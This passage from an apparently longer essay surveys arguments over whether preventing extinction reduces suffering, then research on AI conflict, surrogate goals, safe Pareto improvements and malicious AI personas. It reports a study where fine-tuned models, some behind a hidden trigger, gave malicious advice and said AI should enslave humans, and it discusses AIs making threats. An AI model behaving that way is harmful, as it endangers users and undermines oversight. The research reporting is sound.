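These thresholds are low. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the survivors' civilisation would cause twice as much suffering as ours, w is 10 per cent, which exceeds the threshold if recovery is 93 per cent likely but not if it is 80 per cent likely. Gloor thought a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, but had little confidence in this. Without fossil fuels, people would be poorer at each stage of technology. They might also have lived in settled societies for longer by the time they caught up with us, and slower progress might spread power more evenly.

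He tentatively judged that the harm from making colonisation more likely outweighed the benefits of a more stable world. He was a little more confident that a project would be bad by downside-focused standards if its only effect were to help survivors rebuild. Real projects seldom have only one effect. Developing foods that people could produce after a disaster might not change whether survivors rebuilt, but might let them start from a less desperate position.

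### Why AI is different

A pandemic or nuclear war would set technology back, whereas an AI that destroyed humanity would probably go on to colonise space. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore mainly affects who colonises space, rather than whether anyone does. In the inequality above, q is then close to 1, so prevention reduces suffering if the AI would cause even slightly more suffering than people would.

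Gloor thought it probably would be, because an AI with some concern for suffering would accept small losses to avoid it, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations. But he gave only qualified support to alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, partly because an attempt that almost succeeds could be worse than indifference. He considered alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them. He was more enthusiastic about policies to prevent a reckless race to build AI.

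Gloor still did not recommend making extinction more likely. He saw practical reasons for cooperation, and he also thought morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as care for those who suffer. On this view, someone can be downside-focused in deciding whom to help and still respect most people's wish for humanity to continue. He regarded extinction prevention as part of a fair compromise in which its supporters would also fund work on s-risks to make up for some of the expected harm.

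### The case for preventing extinction, and DiGiovanni's replies

Also in 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argued that preventing extinction is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences, with its value ranging from neutral to extremely high depending on the view. DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the case was much less secure than they claimed, and that people concerned about the distant future had better options.

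Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagined humanity spreading through space much as it is now, along with its farmed and wild animals. Their model gave a positive result when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy humans then dominated the total. Weighting by the square root of that number made small wild animals matter more, and the result was negative. DiGiovanni agreed that today's world is a poor guide to the distant future, but warned that anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a great increase in the suffering people cause would have failed to foresee factory farming.

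DiGiovanni also doubted that the prospect of helping wild animals could justify human survival to someone focused on suffering. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. That adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, which cancels the benefit of abolishing all wild animal suffering on Earth.

In the main argument for optimism, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future people, or other powerful beings, will want with what we would want after long reflection. Powerful beings might share our values, care about unrelated things, or hate exactly what we love. There are so many possible goals that the last case should be rare. An AI that wants only paperclips, for instance, has no particular dislike of happy people. We should therefore expect much more deliberate creation of happiness than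 of misery.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this deliberate creation could matter more than side effects. A mind designed to be happy might produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed for work. The human brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, and only part of that supports conscious experience. A small share of resources spent on happiness could therefore outweigh the suffering of many neglected workers.

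DiGiovanni replied that this does not help if no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If enough happiness can make up for it, then a world where enormous numbers of people live in torment can be better than a paradise, as long as it also contains enough other lives that are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. DiGiovanni thought this was a good reason to take suffering-focused views seriously, although those views also have uncomfortable implications.

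Shared values might not protect anyone either. Evolution and culture both favour beings who want more life, so our descendants might reflect carefully, endorse the spread of life and increase suffering as a result. DiGiovanni added that if a good future needs several things together, while agony is bad on its own, a future missing one of them may contain little of value and still contain much that is bad. This reply is stronger, and should trouble some optimists too, because it does not require anyone to give suffering extra weight. It has little force against classical utilitarians, who think happiness alone is enough to make a future good.

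### Other civilisations and rescues

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the possibility of other colonisers should change a pessimist's mind more than an optimist's. Suppose a pessimist expects human colonisation to produce 1 unit of good and 2 of bad, for a net value of −1. If another civilisation would produce the same total of 3 units but half as much good for each unit of bad, it would produce 0.6 of good and 2.4 of bad, for a net value of −1.8. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 30 per cent chance of another civilisation taking our place, which would make the expected value of extinction −0.54 rather than 0. Preventing extinction would then be worth −0.46 rather than −1.

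An optimist who expects 2 units of good and 1 of bad from humans would expect 1.5 of each from the other civilisation. Its net value would be zero, so the optimist has no reason to change course.

In this example the pessimist still thinks that preventing extinction does harm. DiGiovanni showed that, in general, preventing extinction reduces expected suffering only if the others who might colonise space after we die out are more than 1/p times as bad as us, where p is the probability that they do so. If p is 30 per cent, they must be more than 3.3 times as bad, but Tomasik scored aliens as only twice as bad. Late arrivals would also have less of the universe to settle, so they would have to be even worse to meet the condition. DiGiovanni saw little evidence that humans are unusually kind, and noted that we are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate.

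To estimate the value of rescue missions, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start with a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about on reflection. In that case, they assume, future agents will spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving existing suffering or other harm. They also guess that these agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruism as to deliberately doing the opposite. If these agents spend 100 units of resources on altruism:

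- Relief of existing harm: 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 = 5
- Deliberate creation of new harm: 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5

Here, relief is twice the new harm. DiGiovanni thought 10 to 1 was the most optimistic ratio one could defend, since much well-meant effort would go into spreading life. At that ratio, new harm rises to 10 units, twice the relief. The two are equal at 20 to 1, so whether relief exceeds new harm depends on a ratio that nobody can estimate well.

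The calculation also leaves out suffering that future agents would cause unintentionally. This is a serious omission, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects. If a civilisation relieved 5 units of suffering but accidentally caused 50 while pursuing its other goals, it would still increase suffering overall.

### Smaller catastrophes and better cooperation

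Work against extinction also prevents catastrophes that would leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that this effect is half as valuable as preventing extinction itself. They doubt that survivors would recover today's more humane values, and they cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead in support. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* expresses the same doubt. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful and expected a rebuilt civilisation to recover most of what he valued.

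DiGiovanni accepted that a catastrophe might make people's values worse, and thought it promising to prevent disasters that would end global cooperation. But people who work against extinction often choose which dangers to work on because they could kill everyone, and the dangers most likely to do that are not necessarily the most likely to leave a crueller society behind. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also pointed out that reducing extinction risk often requires countries to cooperate, which makes the world more peaceful. DiGiovanni replied that anyone who mainly wants cooperation should promote it directly.

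Tomasik changed his mind for a related reason. He told Brauner and Grosse-Holz that he no longer supported efforts to reduce non-AI existential risks, because some dangers, such as the malicious use of biotechnology, now seemed to him too likely to kill everyone rather than merely cause chaos. In the earlier inequality, this lowers q and raises the threshold for w.

Even Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe most targeted work against extinction as unexciting or neutral for someone whose values are strongly suffering-focused, settled and unusual, though they make an exception for AI. DiGiovanni gives such a person much the same practical advice, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what everyone else should do. Moral uncertainty does not settle that dispute, because it should make committed suffering-focused people more favorable to extinction prevention but also make those who weigh happiness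 and suffering equally less sure of it.

### Leaving the decision to our descendants

If we do not know whether colonising space would be good, we could keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide. They could still choose not to colonise, whereas extinction would remove the choice. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Descendants would have to meet demanding conditions to use this option well. They would need good values and a better understanding of colonisation than ours. They would also need to resist the profits to be made in space, and to stop every group that wanted to leave. People who could do all this would probably colonise space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented values for colonisation:

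| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they stay at home |
| Good and bad things both matter | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option is worth 2.5, but it does not prevent the −100 case, because indifferent agents would have no reason to use it. In another model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at 0.07.

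Gloor made the same objection, saying that following the argument would mean acting on downside-focused values only if careful, compassionate people ended up in control, which is when those values are least needed. Rozendal's *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019) also finds little option value in preventing extinction.

Gloor still gave the argument some weight. Our descendants might discover that failing to act would allow more suffering than they would cause by colonising space, or find other s-risks that only they could reduce. He thought this should matter a good deal to someone who already considers upside-focused views fairly likely, but could not make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who thinks those views very unlikely. If option value depends on who will be in control, it is also a reason to improve their values and institutions,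 because people who survive might still choose badly.

### When the remedy adds to the risk

Vinding and Baumann have pointed out that interventions can increase s-risks as well as reduce them, whether the goal is to prevent extinction or to reduce s-risks directly. Efforts to align AI, for example, might prevent enormous suffering or make a particularly bad failure possible.

Suppose a bold project has a 60 per cent chance of reducing future suffering by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by 10. Its expected benefit is 2 units, which falls to zero if the odds are even. A cautious project that could change suffering by only 4 units in either direction, but has a 90 per cent chance of helping, is better, with an expected benefit of 3.2 units. That benefit would still be positive if the chance of helping were only 60 per cent. When a project could have large effects in either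 direction, people should therefore put a lot of effort into finding out how it could go wrong, rather than judge it by its best possible result.

### Imposing risks on people who cannot consent

All these arguments compare total benefits and harms. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (*Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, 2025), Knutsson instead asks when it is acceptable to expose other people to a risk. Knutsson thinks this is especially hard to justify if the harm could be extreme, the people at risk have not consented, and someone else would benefit. It is harder still if the benefit is "pure", meaning it does not reduce anything bad.

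Knutsson compares filling space with happy beings to speeding in a car only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Speeding slightly endangers pedestrians, so it is wrong for that purpose, though it may be right when taking an injured person to hospital. The victims of a terrible future could not consent to the risk, and they would not have enjoyed the good future if things had gone well, because different individuals would have existed in it.

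Knutsson does not regard a lifeless planet as a disaster, and takes the same view of the absence of new happy beings. On this view, the deaths in an extinction matter just as other involuntary deaths do, and ten billion are worse than ten million because there are more of them. Knutsson concludes that we should generally prevent extinction only by measures that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least do not increase it.

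This is a good argument against creating a vast population for its own sake, but a weaker one against stopping a pandemic. People would stop a pandemic mainly to save lives, which looks more like the drive to hospital. As *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out, extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, a huge harm even if creating happy people has no value.

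Knutsson objects that people who save themselves in this way may benefit at the expense of future victims. But a doctor who saves a child also makes it possible for that child's descendants to suffer, and few of us think the doctor needs their consent. Knutsson could answer that the possible harm from space colonisation is far greater. That answer depends on how likely the harm is, so even this approach relies on estimates that Gloor, DiGiovanni and the optimists disagree about.

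### Survival or a better future

Recent work has moved the debate towards improving the future. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is how good the future will be, on average, if we do. Forethought argues that raising Flourishing deserves about as much priority as raising Surviving. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that raising Flourishing might deserve more.

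Suppose Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best future we could achieve. The future is worth the product of the two, 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. These figures measure only how much room there is for improvement. If survival were much easier to influence, it could still be the better thing to work on.

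The model also shows where the two camps disagree. If Flourishing is −0.1 instead, making survival certain lowers the value of the future from −0.08 to −0.1. Raising Flourishing helps whether it starts above or below zero, so people can support it without agreeing on whether the future will be good. But they may disagree about what counts as raising it. MacAskill's main concern is that a fairly good future could fall far short of a great one. Making happy people happier would narrow that gap without relieving anyone's suffering.

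In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), one participant argued that extinction prevention's wider support makes progress easier, while work on values is more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing. The book chapter discussed in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* grants that most future lives will be good and that more of them would be better, but disputes that preventing extinction is therefore a uniquely good use of money. Providing bed nets and changing attitudes to having children can also affect how many people will live.

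### What both camps can support

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less about why. They can still agree on particular projects. The table applies Gloor's reasoning to several projects that reduce extinction risk or help civilisation recover.

| Project | Likely effect on s-risks |
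|---|---|
| Preventing a reckless race to build AI | Reduces them |
| AI safety work that guards against the worst failures | Reduces them |
| AI safety work that pays little attention to those failures | Roughly neutral or slightly reduces them |
| Preventing wars between great powers | Reduces them if lasting peace matters more than the higher chance of colonisation |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | Unclear, and may increase them |
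| Helping survivors rebuild | Probably increases them, unless it mainly makes rebuilding less desperate |

The first two projects are the easiest to agree on. Preventing war is also a good candidate, since most wars would leave survivors and peace now may prevent crueller conflicts later. Knutsson suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering today and might discourage future attacks by making them less rewarding.

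Agreement is harder on risks of human extinction. Upside-focused people have the strongest reason to prevent them, but downside-focused people cannot count on prevention to avert a worse civilisation, since extinction would leave no survivors to build one. For these risks, Gloor's compromise is more realistic than a shared project. Upside-focused people would keep protecting humanity without opposition from downside-focused people, and would also fund some of the work to make vast suffering less likely in a long future.

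## From 2019: the s-risk research programme

AI safety work appeals to both camps when it guards against the worst failures, but researchers first have to work out what those failures are and how to prevent them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for studying one kind of failure, conflict between powerful AI systems or between people who use them. It covers AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Conflicts would probably become more destructive as the parties became more capable. DiGiovanni points out that AI systems might cause suffering as a tactic in such a conflict even if none of them had suffering as a goal in itself.

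### Why capable agents might still fight

War is wasteful, so two rational sides that agreed on its likely outcome should both prefer a settlement. Clifton starts from three explanations the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why rational sides may still fight. They may be unable to commit to keeping the peace, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may want something they cannot divide.

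The last explanation is the weakest. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would do each side damage worth 20. The first country can expect 40 from fighting and the second 20. If both trusted a computer simulation of the war, they could give the whole territory to the simulated winner and expect 60 and 40 instead. This works only if the sides can make binding commitments, because the loser would have to honour the result.

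Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose each country may secretly be strong enough to expect a 70 per cent chance of victory over an opponent of unknown strength. To be sure of peace, a settlement must offer each side at least 70 minus the damage it would suffer in a war. If that damage is 10 for each side, the two shares come to 120, more than the 100 the territory is worth. Peace is certain only if the damage is at least 20 for each side. Clifton cites a proof by Fey and Ramsay that, in a broad class of such disputes, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is damaging enough. Agents that could fight with little damage to themselves might therefore find it harder to stay at peace.

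AI systems might be better than people at keeping promises, because they could inspect each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each side submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Neither side can then gain by submitting a different program.

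But binding commitments can also cause conflict. Clifton models this as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither swerves, each scores −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first, but if both do it at once, they crash. Similarly, two AIs might each commit to fighting unless they get 60 per cent of some resource, before learning that the other has made the same commitment.

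It is unclear whether they would be safer if they could watch each other. They might notice a dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but they would also have more reason to make one, since a commitment can only deter the other side if the other side sees it. Clifton suggests that each side could instead commit to fight only if the other refuses a particular division of the resource. Both should prefer this to risking a conflict, but it fails if they disagree about what division is fair.

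Threats raise a similar problem. Once a victim has refused to give in, carrying out the threat only leaves the threatener worse off, so a rational victim might ignore the threat. But people often reject unfair offers even when accepting would leave them better off, and AI systems trained alongside one another might develop the same habit. A threatener may also want a reputation for following through, or may have given up the ability to back down.

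Almost every value system would benefit from fewer destructive conflicts. Those who expect to gain from threats are the most likely to object. Clifton worries that the research could backfire by teaching people to make threats more credible. He also notes the argument that some Cold War strategists did harm by applying idealised models of rationality too literally.

### Surrogate goals

One way to limit the damage from threats is to give them a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in 2017.

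In the earlier extortion example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. Suppose Bob hands the decision to an AI agent designed to care as much about Alice burning a sum of her own money as about her mistreating the animals. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses to pay, she burns it and no animals suffer.

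Clifton's scores for a threat of this kind show why Alice would switch:

| Alice threatens to | Bob's agent | Alice's score | Score the agent acts on | Bob's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreat animals | Gives in | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Mistreat animals | Refuses | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| Burn money | Gives in | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Burn money | Refuses | −1.9 | −10 | 0 |

Suppose the agent gives in to 80 per cent of threats of either kind. Alice can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 from threatening the animals and 3.62 from threatening to burn money, because she loses slightly less if she has to carry out the second threat. She therefore chooses the harmless threat. Bob's expected loss falls from 6 to 4, and the whole difference comes from threats that Alice carries out.

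This depends on the agent treating both kinds of threat alike. If it gave in to only half of the threats to burn money, because it knew that no real harm would follow, Alice could expect 1.55 from them and would go back to threatening animals. If it always gave in, she could expect 5, so she would have more reason to make threats, and Bob would lose 5 each time instead of 4.

Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. An advanced AI's goals may be hard to see from outside, so it might have to demonstrate them through its behaviour, perhaps by spending resources to protect something worthless. Clifton raises another difficulty. The reasoning that leads an agent to adopt one surrogate goal could lead it to adopt a second to protect the first, and then a third. If each had to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, the agent might end up giving away far more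 than Bob intended.

People who prioritise reducing suffering are especially vulnerable to extortion, so they have much to gain from surrogate goals. People with other values can protect what they care about in the same way, and Alice loses nothing. But Bob still pays her most of the time. Someone who thinks it wrong to reward extortion might prefer an agent that never gives in, even though Alice would then sometimes carry out a real threat.

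### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model is helping. In one, a fraudulent company says it will spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario had one version with an ordinary threat, one with a threat to burn the same amount of money, and one with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse.

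The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before they changed anything. They then tried to make it give in equally often to the threat to burn money, using four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to respond to both threats in the same way.
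- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. Each step used a separate prompt, so the model did not see the original threat when it made its decision.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The researchers then checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 per cent when it did not. Oesterheld and colleagues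 therefore favoured the three-step procedure overall.

Their evidence is limited. GPT-3.5, the only model they fine-tuned, refused so many translations that the three-step procedure produced results for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Before the researchers added special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, which suggests that the models did not understand threats very well.

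The experiment also left out the threatener's decision. It showed that an agent can be made to respond in nearly the same way to both threats, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one. The scenarios were simple too, with one obvious surrogate for each threat. If a victim could also call the police or answer rumours with an advertising campaign, the matching response to a threat to burn money would be harder to define. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

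### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a more general idea that Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A change to the way agents bargain is a *safe* Pareto improvement if it does this no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. The agents therefore don't need to agree on who would have won a conflict.

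Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with another version of Chicken. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving, and a binding contract turns the two answers into real actions and payments.

| Players' choices | Scores in the original game | Scores under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
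| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each score under the contract is half the original plus 2.5. The players therefore rank all outcomes, and all gambles between them, as before, so they have the same reasons to dare or swerve. But no outcome is worse for either player, and a clash is much less harmful.

The better results are possible because the second player has a third option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this freely, but the contract can require it and make the first player hand over part of the 8. If both write "dare", the contract uses a lottery that leads to a crash five times out of twelve and otherwise makes both swerve.

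Sauerberg and Oesterheld then generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Contracts that combined written choices with payments produced safe improvements far more often than earlier methods. Because the games were random, this result shows how flexible the contracts are, but not how often real rivals could use them. Many games had several safe improvements, so the players would still have to agree on one. Payments tended to make that harder because they allowed more ways to divide the gains.

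*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a form called renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original demands but adds a conditional clause. If the demands prove incompatible and the other agent also has a suitable clause, both switch to a less wasteful outcome. The two AIs that each demanded 60 per cent might then settle the dispute by a simulated war instead of a real one.

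Agents might still have reasons to refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview* lists three obstacles: agents may demand more, worry about appearing aggressive, and disagree about which improvement to adopt. Higher demands could cancel the benefit. If an agreement halved the damage from each conflict but encouraged demands that made conflict twice as likely, the expected damage would stay the same.

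A safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties whose interests it takes into account. For example, two AIs could settle a war by simulating it instead of fighting. Both might prefer this, but a negative utilitarian might not if the simulation were so detailed that the simulated soldiers suffered. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a broader idea, a safe improvement, that lets the person choosing the rules rank outcomes by a standard other than the parties' interests. Someone concerned with suffering could use it to look for rules that reduce suffering however the parties play.

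### Near misses

AI could also cause vast suffering without conflict. An AI with goals unrelated to ours would have no particular reason to create suffering, but one that almost shared our goals might. DiGiovanni's example is an AI that cares about sentient minds but has a mistaken idea of happiness, so it deliberately creates huge numbers of minds that turn out to be miserable. A related but harmless error happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug reversed the aim of a language model's training and the model learned to produce the text that people rated worst.

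Progress in alignment could make this kind of failure more likely even as it made complete failure less likely. Some invented numbers show when that would matter:

| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Units of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares human goals | 50% | 60% | 1 |
| AI is indifferent | 49% | 38% | 10 |
| Near miss | 1% | 2% | N |

Progress prevents 1.1 units of expected suffering by making an indifferent AI less likely, and adds 0.1 because a future under human goals still contains a little suffering. The extra near misses add 0.01 × N, where N is the suffering one near miss causes. The total falls only if N is less than 100 units, which is ten times the suffering an indifferent AI causes. Nobody knows whether N is below that threshold, which is one reason DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

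Researchers could instead try to design AI so that small errors do not lead to the worst outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar to surrogate goals for this purpose. For example, designers could make an AI regard some harmless event, such as the appearance of a certain symbol on paper, as worse than anything else. If an error then reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the world with that symbol rather than suffering.

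All value systems have reason to avoid near misses, but they may disagree about how much to give up to avoid them. A downside-focused person would consider it a great success to end up with an indifferent AI instead of a near miss. An upside-focused person might hardly care, since both outcomes lose nearly everything good about the future. They would object if the precaution made full success even slightly less likely.

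### Malicious AI and malevolent people

An AI might also learn to be malicious. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies personas, the characters that a language model can take on. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to half of a model's answers were misaligned.

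When the training examples said that the user wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become malicious, so the code alone was not the cause. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only after a certain trigger. The malicious answers also appeared only after the trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss them.

In 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards. In a simple demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered English questions in English after training.

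Even with this remedy, prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. In 2026 Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by including clearly safe examples with varied ordinary prompts in the training data. Making 5 per cent of the data safe examples was enough, provided the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in a comparison model trained on clean data.

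A hostile chatbot is very different from an AI that causes astronomical suffering. Still, if powerful AI could become malicious by accident, it would help to know how. Anyone who uses AI has reason to want this research, even if they have no special concern for the distant future.

Control over AI does not help if the person in control is cruel. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann argued for reducing the influence of malevolent people, meaning those with strongly Machiavellian, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. These traits tend to occur together, so someone who enjoys causing pain may also be unusually eager for power and good at manipulating others to get it. With advanced technology, such a person might establish a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely.

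Baumann recommends keeping people with these traits out of powerful positions, but they would be difficult to identify. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 90 malevolent people and 990 others, so about 92 per cent of those flagged would not be malevolent. Rulers could also use accusations of malevolence to get rid of their rivals.

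DiGiovanni's suggestions for AI companies avoid this problem because they do not require judging anyone's character. Stronger security would make an AI system harder to steal, and checks and balances would stop any one person from controlling it. Upside-focused people should welcome both, since a permanent dictatorship could also prevent a flourishing future.

People who are not sadists can also cause terrible suffering if they believe that wrongdoers deserve it. DiGiovanni worries about rulers who could punish people without limit, and suggests arguing against pure retribution, the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Opposing retribution is more divisive than opposing sadism, because many people see some version of that view as part of justice.

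### Risk factors, institutions and moral concern

In 2019 Baumann began to look for risk factors, conditions that make many different s-risks more likely. This approach is useful when nobody can predict which disaster will happen. According to Baumann, for example, technology and indifference were enough to produce factory farming, even without malice. He also worries about political polarisation and countries racing each other to build AI, both of which could make people less careful with new technology.

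The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, has studied how political systems could encourage compromise. DiGiovanni explains how such systems could protect beings without power. Where parties have to bargain, a minority of voters who care about digital minds could win protections for them through moral trade, as the minority delegates do in the moral parliament. A majority that could get everything it wanted without bargaining might object. Stable institutions can also preserve bad laws, so stability is more helpful once the laws protect everyone who can suffer.

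Trying to reduce s-risks by widening moral concern to animals and digital minds could backfire, because people who come to value such minds may want to create more of them. Suppose 2 per cent of digital minds would be miserable, and greater concern halves that share but also leads people to create three times as many minds. The number of miserable minds would rise by half. A classical utilitarian might still welcome this outcome, because there would be more than three times as many happy minds, but a downside-focused person would not.

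A near miss could also be worse if an AI's makers had tried to teach it to care about more kinds of beings, because it might then harm all of them. DiGiovanni considers it safer to promote a norm against actions that risk suffering on a huge scale. Under such a norm, people should avoid harming digital minds, but it doesn't imply that they should create as many as possible.

Promoting suffering-focused ethics may provoke others to promote opposing values, so that the two efforts cancel out. It could also lead to drastic action, a risk the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* acknowledged. DiGiovanni therefore recommends offering arguments that open-minded people would find worth considering even if they rejected the conclusion.

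### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that two research agendas, on model personas and safe Pareto improvements, cover most of its current work. It still draws on Clifton's 2020 agenda but describes its own list of priority areas from that year as outdated. In its review of 2025, the Center said it hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why the Center does not rely on advanced AI to discover these agreements. AI systems, or the people directing them, might first make commitments that rule the agreements out, or act in ways that give others less reason to agree. A follow-up, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), describes how to test current models for such behaviour and the reasoning behind it.

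The Center is also building a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to measure how well AI systems understand safe Pareto improvements. Systems that did well could take over some of the research. The Center said in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that very limited capacity was holding this agenda back. It ran a four-week online course in August 2026 to find and train more people.

The Center for Reducing Suffering has a broader focus. DiGiovanni lists the philosophy of suffering-focused ethics and the work on political systems among the center's priorities. Ajantaival's 2025 recommendations, such as discouraging fanaticism and strengthening cooperation, follow the same approach. This broader work may help against dangers nobody has foreseen, while the narrower work on AI depends more on a particular account of what could go wrong.

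### How far anyone can measure progress

Researchers can measure whether a model treats two threats alike or how often it gives malicious answers, but not whether changing these behaviours makes astronomical suffering less likely. We have only one history to observe, so we cannot detect such an effect by counting disasters. If a project lowered the probability of an s-risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, reliably detecting the difference that way would take about 150,000 histories with the project and as many without it.

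They therefore have to rely on a chain of smaller claims. Surrogate goals, for example, help only if developers adopt them, the agent follows them correctly and threateners accept them. If the probabilities are 10, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed, surrogate goals would remove 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 per cent of the harm from threats that agents carry out. Better training might raise the second probability to 80 per cent and double the benefit. The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues provides evidence about that probability, but almost none about the other two.

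Broader work is even harder to assess. Researchers could record whether polarisation had fallen or more countries protected animals, but they would still have to guess how those changes would affect a civilisation centuries later. DiGiovanni looks for things that people can influence soon and that would then last, such as the goals of the first AI powerful enough to prevent anyone from changing them. Researchers would then have fewer later events to predict, but they must still know which goals would lead to less suffering.

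Some of the people closest to the programme take this problem seriously. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé consider what to do when we have no idea whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad. They explore the common-sense view that we should set those effects aside and judge the action by its other effects, and conclude that this would favour helping those alive in the near future over trying to improve the distant future.

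## 2019 to 2026: cooperation and unilateral action in practice

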